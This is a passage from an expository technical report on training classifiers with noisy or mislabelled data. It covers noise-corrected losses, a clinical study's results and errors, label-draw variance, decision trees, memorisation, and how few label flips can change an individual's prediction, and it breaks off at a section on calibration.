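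For images, ignoring the noise works well if the labels are used to train only part of the model. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the output of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They tested it on small photographs with labeling mistakes made by people. On a ten-class set with 40% of the labels wrong, it was 95.7% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the best specialised method. On a 100-class set, it was 83.2% accurate, compared with 73.8% for the best specialised method. The specialised methods did not use DINOv2, so much of the lead on the 100-class set may come from better features.

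Some impressive results for noisy-label methods come from the easy, symmetric case, where both classes have the same flip rate. Natarajan and colleagues report over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels in each class flipped, against about 91% with clean labels. Equal flip rates make the correct weights equal, so the method reduces, as they note, to an ordinary classifier with no correction.

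The same caution applies to recent pretrained models for tables, which read a labeled table and predict new rows without further training:

- *TabPFN* (2025), a study of the model of that name, found that with 30% of labels flipped in each class it came close to the best possible classifier, given at least 5,000 training cases.
- *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN ranked cases just as well after random flips of 35% of the labels.
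- *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a similar model, describes a test on six datasets with up to half the training labels replaced by random ones. The new model tended to lose less accuracy than methods based on decision trees.
- In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN's lead over older classifiers on image, text and sound data grew as symmetric noise rose to 20%.

None of these tests used noise that affects one class much more than the other, so they don't show how well the models would perform if trained on labels from a hospital that misses cases.

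### Other ways to train on noisy labels

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, sort the main methods for neural networks into four families:

- Some methods estimate the chance that each class gets each label, and use it to correct the training. Natarajan and colleagues' loss is an early relative.
- Some make it harder for a network to memorise individual labels, for example by changing the loss.
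- Some train only on cases whose labels are probably right. In Co-teaching, two networks learn side by side, and each passes on to the other the cases that it finds easiest to fit.
- Some discard the suspicious labels but keep the cases, letting the network supply new labels for them. DivideMix is the best-known example.

The last two families both assume that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. Islam and colleagues point out that Co-teaching and DivideMix therefore fail in the same high-noise settings.

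Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on seven medical image collections, and some worked very well with artificial noise. In one test on pictures of bowel tissue, the noise rate was 50% and some pictures were more likely to be mislabeled than others. Ordinary training ended at 57% accuracy and Co-teaching at 87%, but Co-teaching had an advantage because it was given the noise rate. Stopping ordinary training when accuracy on held-out noisy labels peaked gave 76%.

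Results were much worse with real labeling errors. In one collection, community health workers graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and experts later regraded them. When the researchers used noisy labels to decide when to stop, ordinary training reached 59.4% accuracy by the experts' grades, and the best of the ten methods reached 55.1%. In a larger retinal collection, two methods beat ordinary training, both by less than half a point. On chest X-rays, six methods beat it, and the best scored 39.4%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary training. The researchers' own modification of one method came out ahead in the last two collections and about a point behind in the first.

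Rare classes explain part of the failure. A network is slow to learn a class with few examples, so correct labels in that class look as suspicious as wrong ones. In a collection of skin images with 20% noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labeled example of two classes early in training, and then misclassified all of their test images. Its errors for patients with those conditions would therefore be predictable.

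### The 2025 clinical study

Nagaraj and colleagues tested noise-corrected training on five hospital datasets. Two record whether patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, died in intensive care. The "mortality" dataset records the same outcome for intensive-care patients in general. The "support" dataset records the survival of seriously ill patients over several months, and "lungcancer" records whether patients died within five years of a lung cancer diagnosis.

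The researchers treated the recorded labels as true and then flipped some of the positive ones, at rates of 5%, 20% and 40%. They drew the noise once for each dataset and rate. On each noisy dataset they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and a neural network, each with and without Natarajan and colleagues' correction. They assumed the noise model was correct, which favours the correction.

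For logistic regression at the 40% rate, the error rates on the training cases were:

| Dataset | True error, uncorrected | True error, corrected | Error against noisy labels, uncorrected | Error against noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shock_eicu | 41.0% | 24.3% | 28.2% | 33.5% |
| shock_mimic | 34.9% | 20.1% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| lungcancer | 43.0% | 31.1% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| mortality | 33.2% | 19.4% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
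| support | 44.2% | 33.9% | 29.7% | 38.6% |

At the 40% noise rate, correction lowered the true error by 10 to 17 percentage points. This removed almost all the harm to average accuracy, since the corrected models' true error was within a point of their error at the 5% rate in every dataset. At the 5% rate, where noise had done little harm, correction changed the true error by less than a point and slightly increased it in the support data.

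In all five datasets, however, the corrected model looks worse when judged by the noisy labels. A developer who had only those labels and compared the two models in the usual way would pick the wrong one every time. Noisy labels rank models correctly on average when both classes have equal error rates, but this no longer holds when nearly all errors are missed positives. The better model then predicts "will die" for many patients whom the file lists as survivors. A developer who knows the noise rate can avoid this mistake by comparing the models' average corrected loss on held-out cases.

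The neural networks benefited less reliably. Correction lowered their true error in all five datasets at the 40% rate, but in 4 of the other 10 comparisons it raised it:

| Dataset and rate | True error, uncorrected | True error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| shock_eicu, 20% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| shock_mimic, 5% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| mortality, 5% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| support, 5% | 28.4% | 28.6% |

These increases are small and may be due to chance, since each setting had only one noise draw. Correction more clearly failed to restore the networks' accuracy at high noise. In shock_eicu, the corrected network's true error was 12.8% at the 5% noise rate and 26.2% at the 40% rate. It was much more accurate than logistic regression at the lower rate but slightly less accurate at the higher one.

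A likely reason is that the corrected loss is right on average only for a model chosen independently of the flips, and a large network can fit individual labels, including wrong ones. Negative losses add to the problem. In the version for models that output probabilities, the loss for a patient with a positive label falls without limit as the network becomes more certain of that label. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its average loss by growing more confident about the positive labels it has memorised, without predicting any better.

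### Reading the study's other figures

Nagaraj and colleagues also report regret and susceptibility for every model, but both figures could have been calculated before training, apart from small random variation, so they are not really findings about the models. In each dataset, susceptibility minus regret is about 50%, which is the share of patients whose true label is negative, so the classes were about equal in size. Flipping 40% of the positive half changes 20% of all labels, and the reported regret is 19.5% to 19.8%. Negative labels then make up 50% + 20% = 70% of the dataset, and the reported susceptibility is 69.3% to 69.9%.

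The classes were also unequal in the original data. According to the paper's appendix, 12.8% of patients died in the mortality data and 16.9% in the lung cancer data. The mortality set used in the study has 20,334 rows, but the appendix lists 7,797 patients, so the researchers may have repeated some patients to even out the classes. If 12.8% of patients died and 40% of those deaths were missed, only about 5% of all labels would be wrong. A negative label would be wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% when the classes are equal, but susceptibility would still rise to 92%.

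The overreliance figures contain an error. The paper defines overreliance as a share of all cases, and it is one of the two kinds of regret, so it cannot exceed regret. Yet for the uncorrected logistic regression on shock_eicu at the 40% rate, the paper reports 22.6% overreliance and 19.7% regret.

The other rows make it possible to recover the right number. Regret is overreliance plus the share of right predictions that look wrong, and true error minus error against the noisy labels is the difference between the same two shares. Half of 19.7% + (41.0% − 28.2%) is therefore the overreliance, about 16% of all cases. The model agreed with 71.8% of the noisy labels, and 16.2 divided by 71.8 is 22.6%. The published figure is evidently the share of wrong predictions *among those that look right*. The same calculation reproduces the other published figures for logistic regression at the 40% rate,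 to within rounding:

| Dataset | Published, uncorrected | Share of all cases, uncorrected | Published, corrected | Share of all cases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shock_eicu | 22.6% | 16.2% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| shock_mimic | 18.8% | 13.6% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| lungcancer | 23.4% | 16.4% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| mortality | 17.3% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| support | 24.3% | 17.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |

The published version is also useful, because staff can use it to judge how far to trust a prediction that matches the record. But the paper's text describes the 23.4% for lungcancer as a share of all cases, made up of patients "with cancer but who are classified as cancer-free". Everyone in that dataset has lung cancer. The figure refers to patients who died within five years although the altered record listed them as survivors and the model predicted they would survive.

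On either measure, correction cuts overreliance by more than half, which is probably its most important benefit for patients. In shock_eicu, the researchers changed the training labels of 19.7% of patients from death to survival. The uncorrected model predicted survival for about four in five of these patients, and the corrected model for about one in four. The rest of the regret consists of correct predictions that look wrong because they disagree with the noisy labels. With correction, these rose from about 3% to 14% of all cases. Staff who trusted the labels might dismiss those correct warnings as false alarms.

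The experiment is also artificial. Hospitals rarely record incorrectly whether a patient died in intensive care, let alone in 40% of cases. The random flips did not depend on the patients' features, whereas doctors are more likely to miss a mild or unusual case than an obvious one. The results are good evidence of what correction does when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how well it would work with the errors in real records.

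### Does corrected training amount to guessing the flips?

Nagaraj and colleagues give a theoretical reason why regret remains after correction. According to their Proposition 4, a model trained with a corrected loss in effect minimises its errors for one noise draw, in which each label is flipped only if a flip is more likely than not. In a large dataset, this draw will almost never match the real one.

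The proposition is false, although the conclusion is right. In the study's own setting, the classes are equal in size and 40% of positives are labelled negative, so positive labels are always correct and negative labels are wrong with probability 28.6%. Every label is therefore more likely to be correct than flipped, and the implied draw contains no flips. Minimising errors for that draw means training on the noisy labels as they are. If the proposition were true, corrected and uncorrected training would produce the same model, but in shock_eicu their true errors were 24.3% and 41.0% respectively.

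Guessing which labels were flipped fails even when the guesses use each patient's features. In the group of 100 patients with a 70% risk, 28 of the 58 negative labels are wrong, or 48%. "Not flipped" is still the better guess for each of those 58 labels, so a model trained on the guessed labels would predict "healthy", while the corrected loss leads to "ill". A model trained on such guesses would predict illness only when the true risk was above 0.71. Correction restores that cut-off to 0.5.

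The proof is wrong because it optimizes the prediction separately for each combination of features and recorded label, which leads to the conclusion that the model should repeat any label that is probably right. A model that predicts from features alone cannot do this, because it must give the same prediction for two patients with identical features, even if their labels differ. It must weigh the group's labels together, so a 48% chance of error in each of 58 labels matters a great deal, even though each label is still probably right.

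The proposition also assumes a loss that is never negative. No such loss can satisfy the proposition's conditions if correct predictions should have a loss of 0 and wrong ones a loss of 1. The loss for correctly predicting that an ill patient is ill must average zero, so without negative values it must be zero for both labels. The loss for wrongly predicting that a healthy patient is ill would then also be zero, rather than 1.

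Finally, the proof uses a different loss from Natarajan and colleagues', although the paper presents the two as analogous. The proof's loss weights each possible true label by its probability given the recorded label and the features. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) proposes weights of this type as an alternative to Natarajan and colleagues' method and reports better results with them. Natarajan and colleagues' correction needs only the two error rates, but to set these weights exactly, a developer would need to know each patient's true risk, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

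None of this affects the result that regret equals the chance of a flip, which holds for any model. Corrected training leaves regret in place because it doesn't estimate which labels are wrong, a simpler reason than Proposition 4 suggests. It uses only the error rate to adjust the loss so that the errors cancel out across many patients.

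## How much can label errors change the prediction for one person?

Different kinds of models differ in how many predictions would have changed under another set of label errors, and by how much. Linear regression is the easiest model to start with because its prediction for any person is a simple formula in the training labels.

### A prediction as a weighted sum of labels

Linear regression multiplies each of a person's features by a coefficient and adds up the results. For a yes/no outcome, developers can code the labels as +1 and −1 and predict "yes" when the total is above zero. Let X be a table with one row per training case and one column per feature, y the list of labels, and θ the list of coefficients. Training finds the θ that minimises the sum of squared differences between Xθ and y. At the minimum the slope is zero, so XᵀXθ = Xᵀy, and therefore:

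θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The prediction for a new person with features x is xᵀθ, or:

prediction = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each z is the weight of one training label. The weights depend on the features of the new person and of the training cases, but not on any label, so a wrong label leaves them unchanged.

With a single feature, the weight of case i is 1/n + (x − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/S, where x̄ is the average value in the training data and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. Suppose five earlier patients had the values 1 to 5 on a blood test, and a new patient has the value 4. Then x̄ is 3, S is 10, and the weights are:

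| Earlier patient's value | Label | Weight | Contribution | Change if the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, so the model predicts "yes". Flipping a label changes the prediction by twice its weight. If the last patient's label had been −1, the prediction would have been −0.6, or "no". Flipping the first patient's label would not change the prediction. The last patient has more weight than the one whose value matches the new patient's, because cases at the ends of a line affect its slope the most.

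### The worst case for k wrong labels

Suppose at most k labels are wrong, and they could be any k. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, give an exact method for finding every prediction that a person could have received:

1. For each training label, calculate how far a flip would raise or lower this person's prediction.
2. Flip the k labels that raise it most. This gives the top of the range.
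3. Go back to the original labels and flip the k that lower it most. This gives the bottom.

The method is exact because flipping one label does not change the effect of flipping another, so the effects add up. In the example, one wrong label puts the prediction between −0.6 and 0.8, and two put it between −1 and 1. If the whole range for k errors lies on one side of zero, no set of k errors could have changed the predicted class, and the prediction is stable.

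The method was also faster than a general-purpose optimiser, taking 2.5 seconds instead of more than eight minutes for 100 people in a set of census income data.

Meyer and colleagues applied it to decisions on American mortgage applications, to census data on whether people in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, and to pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s. The table gives the share of test cases whose predicted class could change:

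| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgage approval | Income over $50,000 | Handwritten 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 38.7% | 49.3% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 66.3% | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 61.2% |
| 5% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 86.9% |

The digit model was 98.9% accurate, yet worst-case errors in 1% of the labels could change its answer for nearly one picture in six. The mortgage and income models were much less accurate, at 61.9% and 76.5%, which suggests that many people were already close to the cut-off.

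The method also covers numeric labels, which can be wrong by different amounts. When the model predicted income in dollars, 8.8% of predictions could move by more than $2,000 if 1% of the recorded incomes could be off by up to $4,000. That share rose to 30.4% with errors of up to $10,000, and to 96.4% if 2% of incomes could be off by that much.

The result depends heavily on which labels are in doubt. When Meyer and colleagues allowed up to 12% of the income labels to be wrong, no matter whose they were, no prediction was stable. When they allowed errors only among Black people recorded as earning less than $50,000, over 95% of predictions were stable, mainly because Black people make up less than 3% of the Wisconsin data. When they allowed errors only among White people recorded as earning more than that, just over 60% were stable. Both restrictions are based on a suspicion that pay is unfair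 by race, but the first treats Black workers as underpaid and the second treats White workers as overpaid. The data don't show which description is better, so choosing between them is a matter of judgment.

Stability also differed between groups. When any label could be wrong, men's income predictions were more stable than women's in four of the five states studied, sometimes by over 20 percentage points. When only Black people's labels could be wrong, predictions became far more stable for White people but only slightly more stable for Black people. We would expect this from the weights, because a person's prediction tends to depend mostly on the labels of similar people.

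Developers can make predictions somewhat more stable with ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large coefficients. The same method still works, but the weights become xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before λ. A larger penalty made more predictions stable but lowered accuracy.

All these figures are worst cases, because they count a person as affected if even one of the many possible sets of wrong labels would change the prediction. Random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a model predicts the share of "yes" labels among 1,000 similar people, half of whom have a "yes", and 10 labels are wrong. The errors move the share by 1 percentage point if they all go the same way, but typically by about 0.3 points if each is equally likely to go either way. With 1,000 wrong labels among 100,000 people, the worst case is still 1 point, but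 the typical change is about 0.03 points. Meyer and colleagues say the most important question for further work is what share of plausible datasets would change a prediction.

### Label-draw variance

*Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) measures typical variation instead of the worst case, but for a different source of uncertainty. It considers outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as whether a borrower misses a payment. Each person has a true probability of the outcome, but the training data records only what happened, which is a single draw from that probability. If the same people lived through the same period again, some outcomes would differ, and so would the model trained on them.

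The label-draw variance for a person is the variance of their predicted probability over such repetitions, with everyone's features held fixed. The paper that introduced it also calls it "regret", but it is unrelated to whether a prediction only looks right.

For logistic regression, they show that the variance is close to:

[p(1 − p)]² × xᵀH⁻¹x, where H = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)xⱼxⱼᵀ

Here p is the person's probability, x is their list of features, and the sum runs over all training cases. The formula follows from how logistic regression works:

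1. The model adds up a person's features, each times a coefficient, to get a score, and converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1.
2. H measures how much information the training data holds about the coefficients. Its inverse, H⁻¹, approximates how much the coefficients vary from draw to draw, and xᵀH⁻¹x is the resulting variance of this person's score.
3. A small change in the score changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Variances scale with the square, which gives the first factor.

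A person whose combination of features is rare in the training data has a large xᵀH⁻¹x, because few cases carry information about people like them.

Two separate groups make this concrete. Suppose everyone in a group has the same features, and the two groups' features do not overlap, so that neither group's labels affect the other's prediction. For a group of n people with probability p, H contributes np(1 − p) in that group's direction, so xᵀH⁻¹x is 1/[np(1 − p)] and the variance is:

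p(1 − p)/n

This is the ordinary variance of a percentage in a sample of n. With a true risk of 30%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.4 percentage points in a group of 1,000 and 10 points in a group of 20. A clinic that treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 35% would almost never treat people in the large group, but would treat people in the small group in 23% of draws, even though the true risk and the method are the same for both.

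George and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the formula can be from the true variance, but working through the limit's constants shows that it applies only to datasets with at least about 11 million cases. The better reason to trust the formula is that it is a standard approximation in statistics and did well in their tests on much smaller datasets.

### Estimating the variance by redrawing labels

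Nobody can rerun the past, and nobody knows the true probabilities in the formula. George and colleagues therefore use the fitted model as a stand-in for the truth:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels and note its predicted probability for each training case.
2. Draw a new label for every case from that probability, so that a person with a predicted risk of 30% gets a "yes" 30% of the time.
3. Train a new model on the new labels and note its predictions.
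4. Repeat many times, and calculate the variance of each person's predictions.

This procedure works for any model that outputs probabilities. To test it, the researchers needed data with known label probabilities. They took the real features of three datasets, on breast cancer, bank telemarketing and sleep apnea, and generated new labels from a logistic regression fitted to the real labels. They repeated the procedure from 100 starting sets of labels, with 300 redraws each time.

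For logistic regression, the estimates mostly clustered around the true variance, but an estimate from any one starting set of labels could be far off, especially in the breast cancer data. This matters because a real developer has only one set of labels. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the estimates varied less but were centred less closely on the true variance.

In the bank data, the problems with estimating variance involved 110 of the more than 41,000 people, all in three rare categories. Some of them had the highest true variance of anyone, and redrawing usually underestimated it. For others, the formula gave a value well above the true variance.

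The variance estimate is unreliable for small groups because it relies on the same few labels as the prediction. If five people share features with nobody else and each has a true risk of 30%, the true standard deviation of their predicted risk is about 20 points. But in 17% of draws, none of the five has the outcome. The model then predicts a risk of practically zero, every redraw gives five more "no" labels, and the estimated variance is zero too. The same happens across a whole dataset if a model fits every training label with complete confidence, because each redraw then reproduces the original labels. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of stability for people in rare groups, and no evidence when the model has overfitted in this way.

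George and colleagues then applied the method to 13,026,081 American home loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, covering 2020 to mid-2024. They trained a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on three-quarters of the loans. The model predicted whether a borrower would ever fall 30 days behind, using 22 facts known before the loan began.

For 98% of loans, the estimated variance was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. The remaining 2% amounts to roughly 200,000 loans or more, and the largest variance was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Even a 1-point change could double the estimate for a borrower with a 1% risk, though it hardly matters for one with a 30% risk. Borrowers who had fallen behind on payments were more likely to have high variance. This is partly built into the measure, since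 most borrowers pay on time and p(1 − p) grows as the risk p rises from near zero towards one half.

### Decision trees: the leaf and the tree

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether their income exceeds a certain level. People who give the same answers end up in the same leaf, and the tree predicts the share of positive labels there. New labels can change that share. They can also change the questions, because training picks the ones that best separate the labels, and a few different labels may make another question slightly better. If that happens near the top of the tree, a person can land in a completely different leaf.

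Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, separates these effects:

total variance = average variance within the leaf + variance between trees

The variance within a leaf of n people is p(1 − p)/n, just as in the two-group case. The variance between trees has no simple formula, so Cavus estimated it by simulation, drawing 200 sets of labels from known probabilities for each of three datasets and growing a new tree on each set. In standard deviations, calculated from the average variances, the results were:

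| Dataset | Within the leaf | Between trees | Ratio of the variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards in Taiwan | 1.0 points | 3.8 points | 15 |
| Home equity loans | 3.9 points | 10.3 points | 7 |
| Bank telemarketing | 1.1 points | 3.9 points | 13 |

Most of the variation therefore comes from the shape of the tree. Requiring larger leaves reduces the variance within them, but in the experiments it also made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

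The paper mistakenly defines the variance between trees as the total variance, which includes the variance within the leaf. The definition should use the variance of the *average* prediction that each tree shape would give. If the experiments followed the printed definition, each ratio should be lower by 1, but the shape of the tree would still be by far the larger source of variance.

### Memorised labels in neural networks

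*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that deep networks can fit their training data even when a substantial share of the labels is random. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must memorize them individually.

Researchers measure a label's effect on the prediction for its own case by comparing networks that did and did not train on that case. The memorisation score is the probability that a network gives the recorded label when the case was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If networks call a clear picture of a dog "cat" 95% of the time after training on it with that label, and 5% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.9. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes that mislabeled cases tend to have high scores, because a network would not have given the recorded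 label unless it had trained on that label.

Retraining once for every case would take far too long. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) describes a faster method, which is to train many networks on random parts of the data and, for each case, compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Researchers can use the same networks to measure how much each training case influences the predictions for other cases, which is what matters for a new patient.

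Networks memorise wrong labels late in training. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports on networks trained with 20% to 80% of their labels wrong. After five passes through the data, the networks gave the correct answer for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled cases and repeated the wrong label for at most 3%. After 200 passes, they repeated 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new cases peaked between the third and sixth pass, before memorisation began, and then fell.

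For people in the training data, a network trained this long almost always predicts their recorded label, whether or not it is correct. For a new person, the prediction depends on which labels the network has learned from similar cases.

### How few labels can change one prediction?

Several groups have searched for the smallest set of training labels that would reverse a given prediction if flipped. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, did this for logistic regression on loan data and four collections of text. They estimated how much flipping each label would change the prediction, then added up the estimates, largest first, until the total should be enough to reverse it. They then retrained the model with those labels flipped to check.

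In one experiment, researchers took comments that people had classified as hate speech or not, and deliberately mislabeled 1,000 of the 9,632 used for training. The model then classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. Correcting the label of one mislabeled comment, "TRUTH NO LIE", would have reversed this prediction.

Without added errors, the sets of training labels to change averaged 67 of 21,120 for loans, 49 of 9,632 for hate speech and 139 of 6,920 for film reviews, or between 0.3% and 2%. Retraining confirmed that relabeling the set flipped the prediction for 39% to 87% of test cases, depending on the dataset, and some of the sets were larger than 2%. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training cases can "always" flip a prediction.

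Yang and colleagues also added random label errors. Up to an error rate of 30%, accuracy barely fell, but individual predictions became more fragile, in that it took clearly fewer further label flips to reverse them. A few predictions were fragile even though the model was very confident in them.

For neural networks, researchers can sometimes test every label. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) used three small datasets from fairness research. For each test person, they chose the training cases whose labels they considered open to doubt, flipped those labels one at a time and retrained the network after each flip. Flipping a single label was enough to change the prediction for 3 of 10 people in a salary dataset, 24 of 121 in a student dataset and 38 of 182 in a dataset of German borrowers.

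Four larger datasets had too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the researchers ranked the labels by their likely effect and flipped up to 0.1% of them. This changed the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested. The share whose prediction could be changed is probably higher, since the search could miss sets of labels that would have worked. Flipping randomly chosen labels, with the same number of attempts, changed the prediction for at most 7.5%.

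Such findings show that changing one label can change a person's prediction, but not that a label error probably did so. If exactly one label would change a woman's prediction on its own, and each label has a 3.5% chance of being wrong (the overall rate in the Coombe Hospital's diabetes records), there is a 3.5% chance that this error occurred. Other combinations of errors could also change her prediction, so her overall risk may be higher, but a changed prediction is still far from certain.

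*Datamodels* by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used the most computation of these studies. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. For each test picture, they fitted a linear formula that gives every training photograph a weight and predicts how a network will do on that picture from the photographs it trained on. For half of the test pictures, mislabeling 35 well-chosen training photographs, or 0.07% of the total, was enough to make networks misclassify the picture. When photographs were removed instead of mislabeled, it took up to 200.

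In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact minimum number of label flips that would change a prediction for one special kind of network. As a network's layers become extremely wide, it behaves like a simpler model. With a strong enough penalty on complexity, that model's yes/no prediction for a person is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels, where each weight measures how similarly the network treats that person and a training case. One can therefore find the minimum by flipping the labels that contribute most to the current answer, largest first, until the answer changes, as in linear regression.

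Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 predictions would stay the same whichever 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training data, were wrong. In another version, ten models each trained on a tenth of the data and then voted, and half of the correct predictions would stay the same with any 219 wrong labels. These figures are far above the 35 that Ilyas and colleagues found, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues started from picture features that another network had learned without labels, which label errors cannot affect. They also used strong penalties that can reduce accuracy somewhat. Their results are exact only for infinitely wide networks and are approximations for ordinary ones, though the approximations improve with width. Still, the contrast suggests that how easily label errors change a prediction depends on how developers train the model as well as on the labels.

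### When more data makes the wrong answer certain

A prediction can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose a group of people with identical features has a true risk of 55%, so "yes" is the better prediction. If the hospital misses a fifth of the positive cases and records no false positives, the expected share of positive labels is 0.8 × 55% = 44%. An uncorrected model predicts "yes" only if more than half of the group's labels are positive, so it will usually predict "no".

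With 25 people in the group, the outcome varies from draw to draw. The model predicts "yes" in 27% of draws and "no" in 73%. With 2,500 people, the share of positive labels is almost always within a few points of 44%, and the chance that it exceeds one half is less than one in a billion. The table shows how often the model makes the worse prediction, "no":

| | 25 similar people | 2,500 similar people |
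|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 31% of draws | Less than one in a million |
| A fifth of positives missed | 73% of draws | Practically always |

More data removes errors due to chance, which are the only errors when the labels are correct, but it doesn't remove the error caused by missed positives. For the small group, the wrong prediction is partly a lottery, since some draws would have avoided it. The large group faces no lottery, because everyone in it gets "no" whichever cases the hospital misses.

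Label-draw variance does not reveal this error. For the group of 2,500, redrawing labels from the fitted model would give shares around 44% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the prediction would look very reliable. Meyer and colleagues' worst-case range can reveal the error if k is large enough. Switching about 151 labels from negative to positive would change the group's prediction to "yes", and the hospital misses about 275 cases in the group.

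Noise-corrected training does the opposite, removing the systematic error but not the effect of chance. If developers know that a fifth of positives are missing, they can lower the cut-off for the share of positive labels from 50% to 40%. The group of 2,500 then gets the better prediction in all but a few of every 100,000 draws, but the group of 25 still gets "no" in 42% of draws.

### Redrawing outcomes is not correcting records

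In their method, George and colleagues suppose that events had turned out differently, whereas correcting a record does not change what happened. They draw this distinction when comparing their measure with that of Nagaraj and colleagues.

Redrawing outcomes can change many individual labels with little change in the overall rate. About 11% of women at the Coombe Hospital have a record of gestational diabetes. At that rate, 110 women in a group of 1,000 with identical features would have such a record. If each woman's outcome were redrawn from an 11% risk, about 196 would get a label different from the recorded one. The share with diabetes would still average 11%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

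Drawing plausible corrections instead means flipping each positive label with probability 18.5% and each negative label with probability 1.7%, the hospital's posterior noise rates. If errors are independent, this changes only about 35 labels. The prediction's standard deviation is smaller, at 0.6 points, but its average moves to 10.5% because the records contain more false diagnoses than missed ones. Redrawing outcomes would therefore overstate how much the hospital's recording errors make the prediction vary, and would not show whether they raise or lower it. Ambiguity is based on plausible corrections instead.

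## Why do accuracy, AUC and calibration not show the problem?

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, AUC and calibration. Each is an average over many people, so it can stay the same when a different set of label errors changes the predictions for some of them. Developers also calculate all three from test labels, which may be wrong in the same ways as the training labels.

### Accuracy

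Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 patients and each is wrong about 100 of them, so both are 90% accurate. On a yes/no question, two models disagree about a patient exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Therefore:

disagreements = errors of model A + errors of model B − 2 × shared errors

If both models are wrong about the same 100 patients, they never disagree. If they share no errors, they disagree on 200 patients, or 20%. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 errors and disagree on about 180 patients. Both models are 90% accurate in every case.

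Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same accuracy give different predictions for the same person. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove that if the best model has error rate e and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree about at most a fraction 2e + ε of people.

They also give a small example that reaches this limit. It has 100 people described by two yes/no features, and those with exactly one of the features have the outcome. Four linear models tie for best, each wrong about a different 25 people. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which of the four the developer picks.

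Marx and colleagues then searched for such conflicts in a public dataset of people scored by the COMPAS risk tool. They found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, at least one model within that 1% margin gave a different prediction from the best model's. They call this share "ambiguity", but Nagaraj and colleagues use the word for a different quantity, which they estimate by retraining on corrected labels.

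### AUC

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Medical papers also call it the AUROC or the c-statistic.

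Here are two models' predictions for four patients:

| Patient | True answer | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | Healthy | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | Healthy | 10% | 50% |

An ill patient can be paired with a healthy one in four ways, and each model ranks three of these pairs correctly. Model A misranks the pair of patients 2 and 3, and Model B misranks the pair of patients 1 and 4. Both models therefore have an AUC of 0.75, but their predicted risks differ by 40 or 50 percentage points for every patient.

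AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would stay the same if a model halved everyone's predicted risk. But the lower number would matter a great deal to a patient deciding whether to have surgery.

### Calibration

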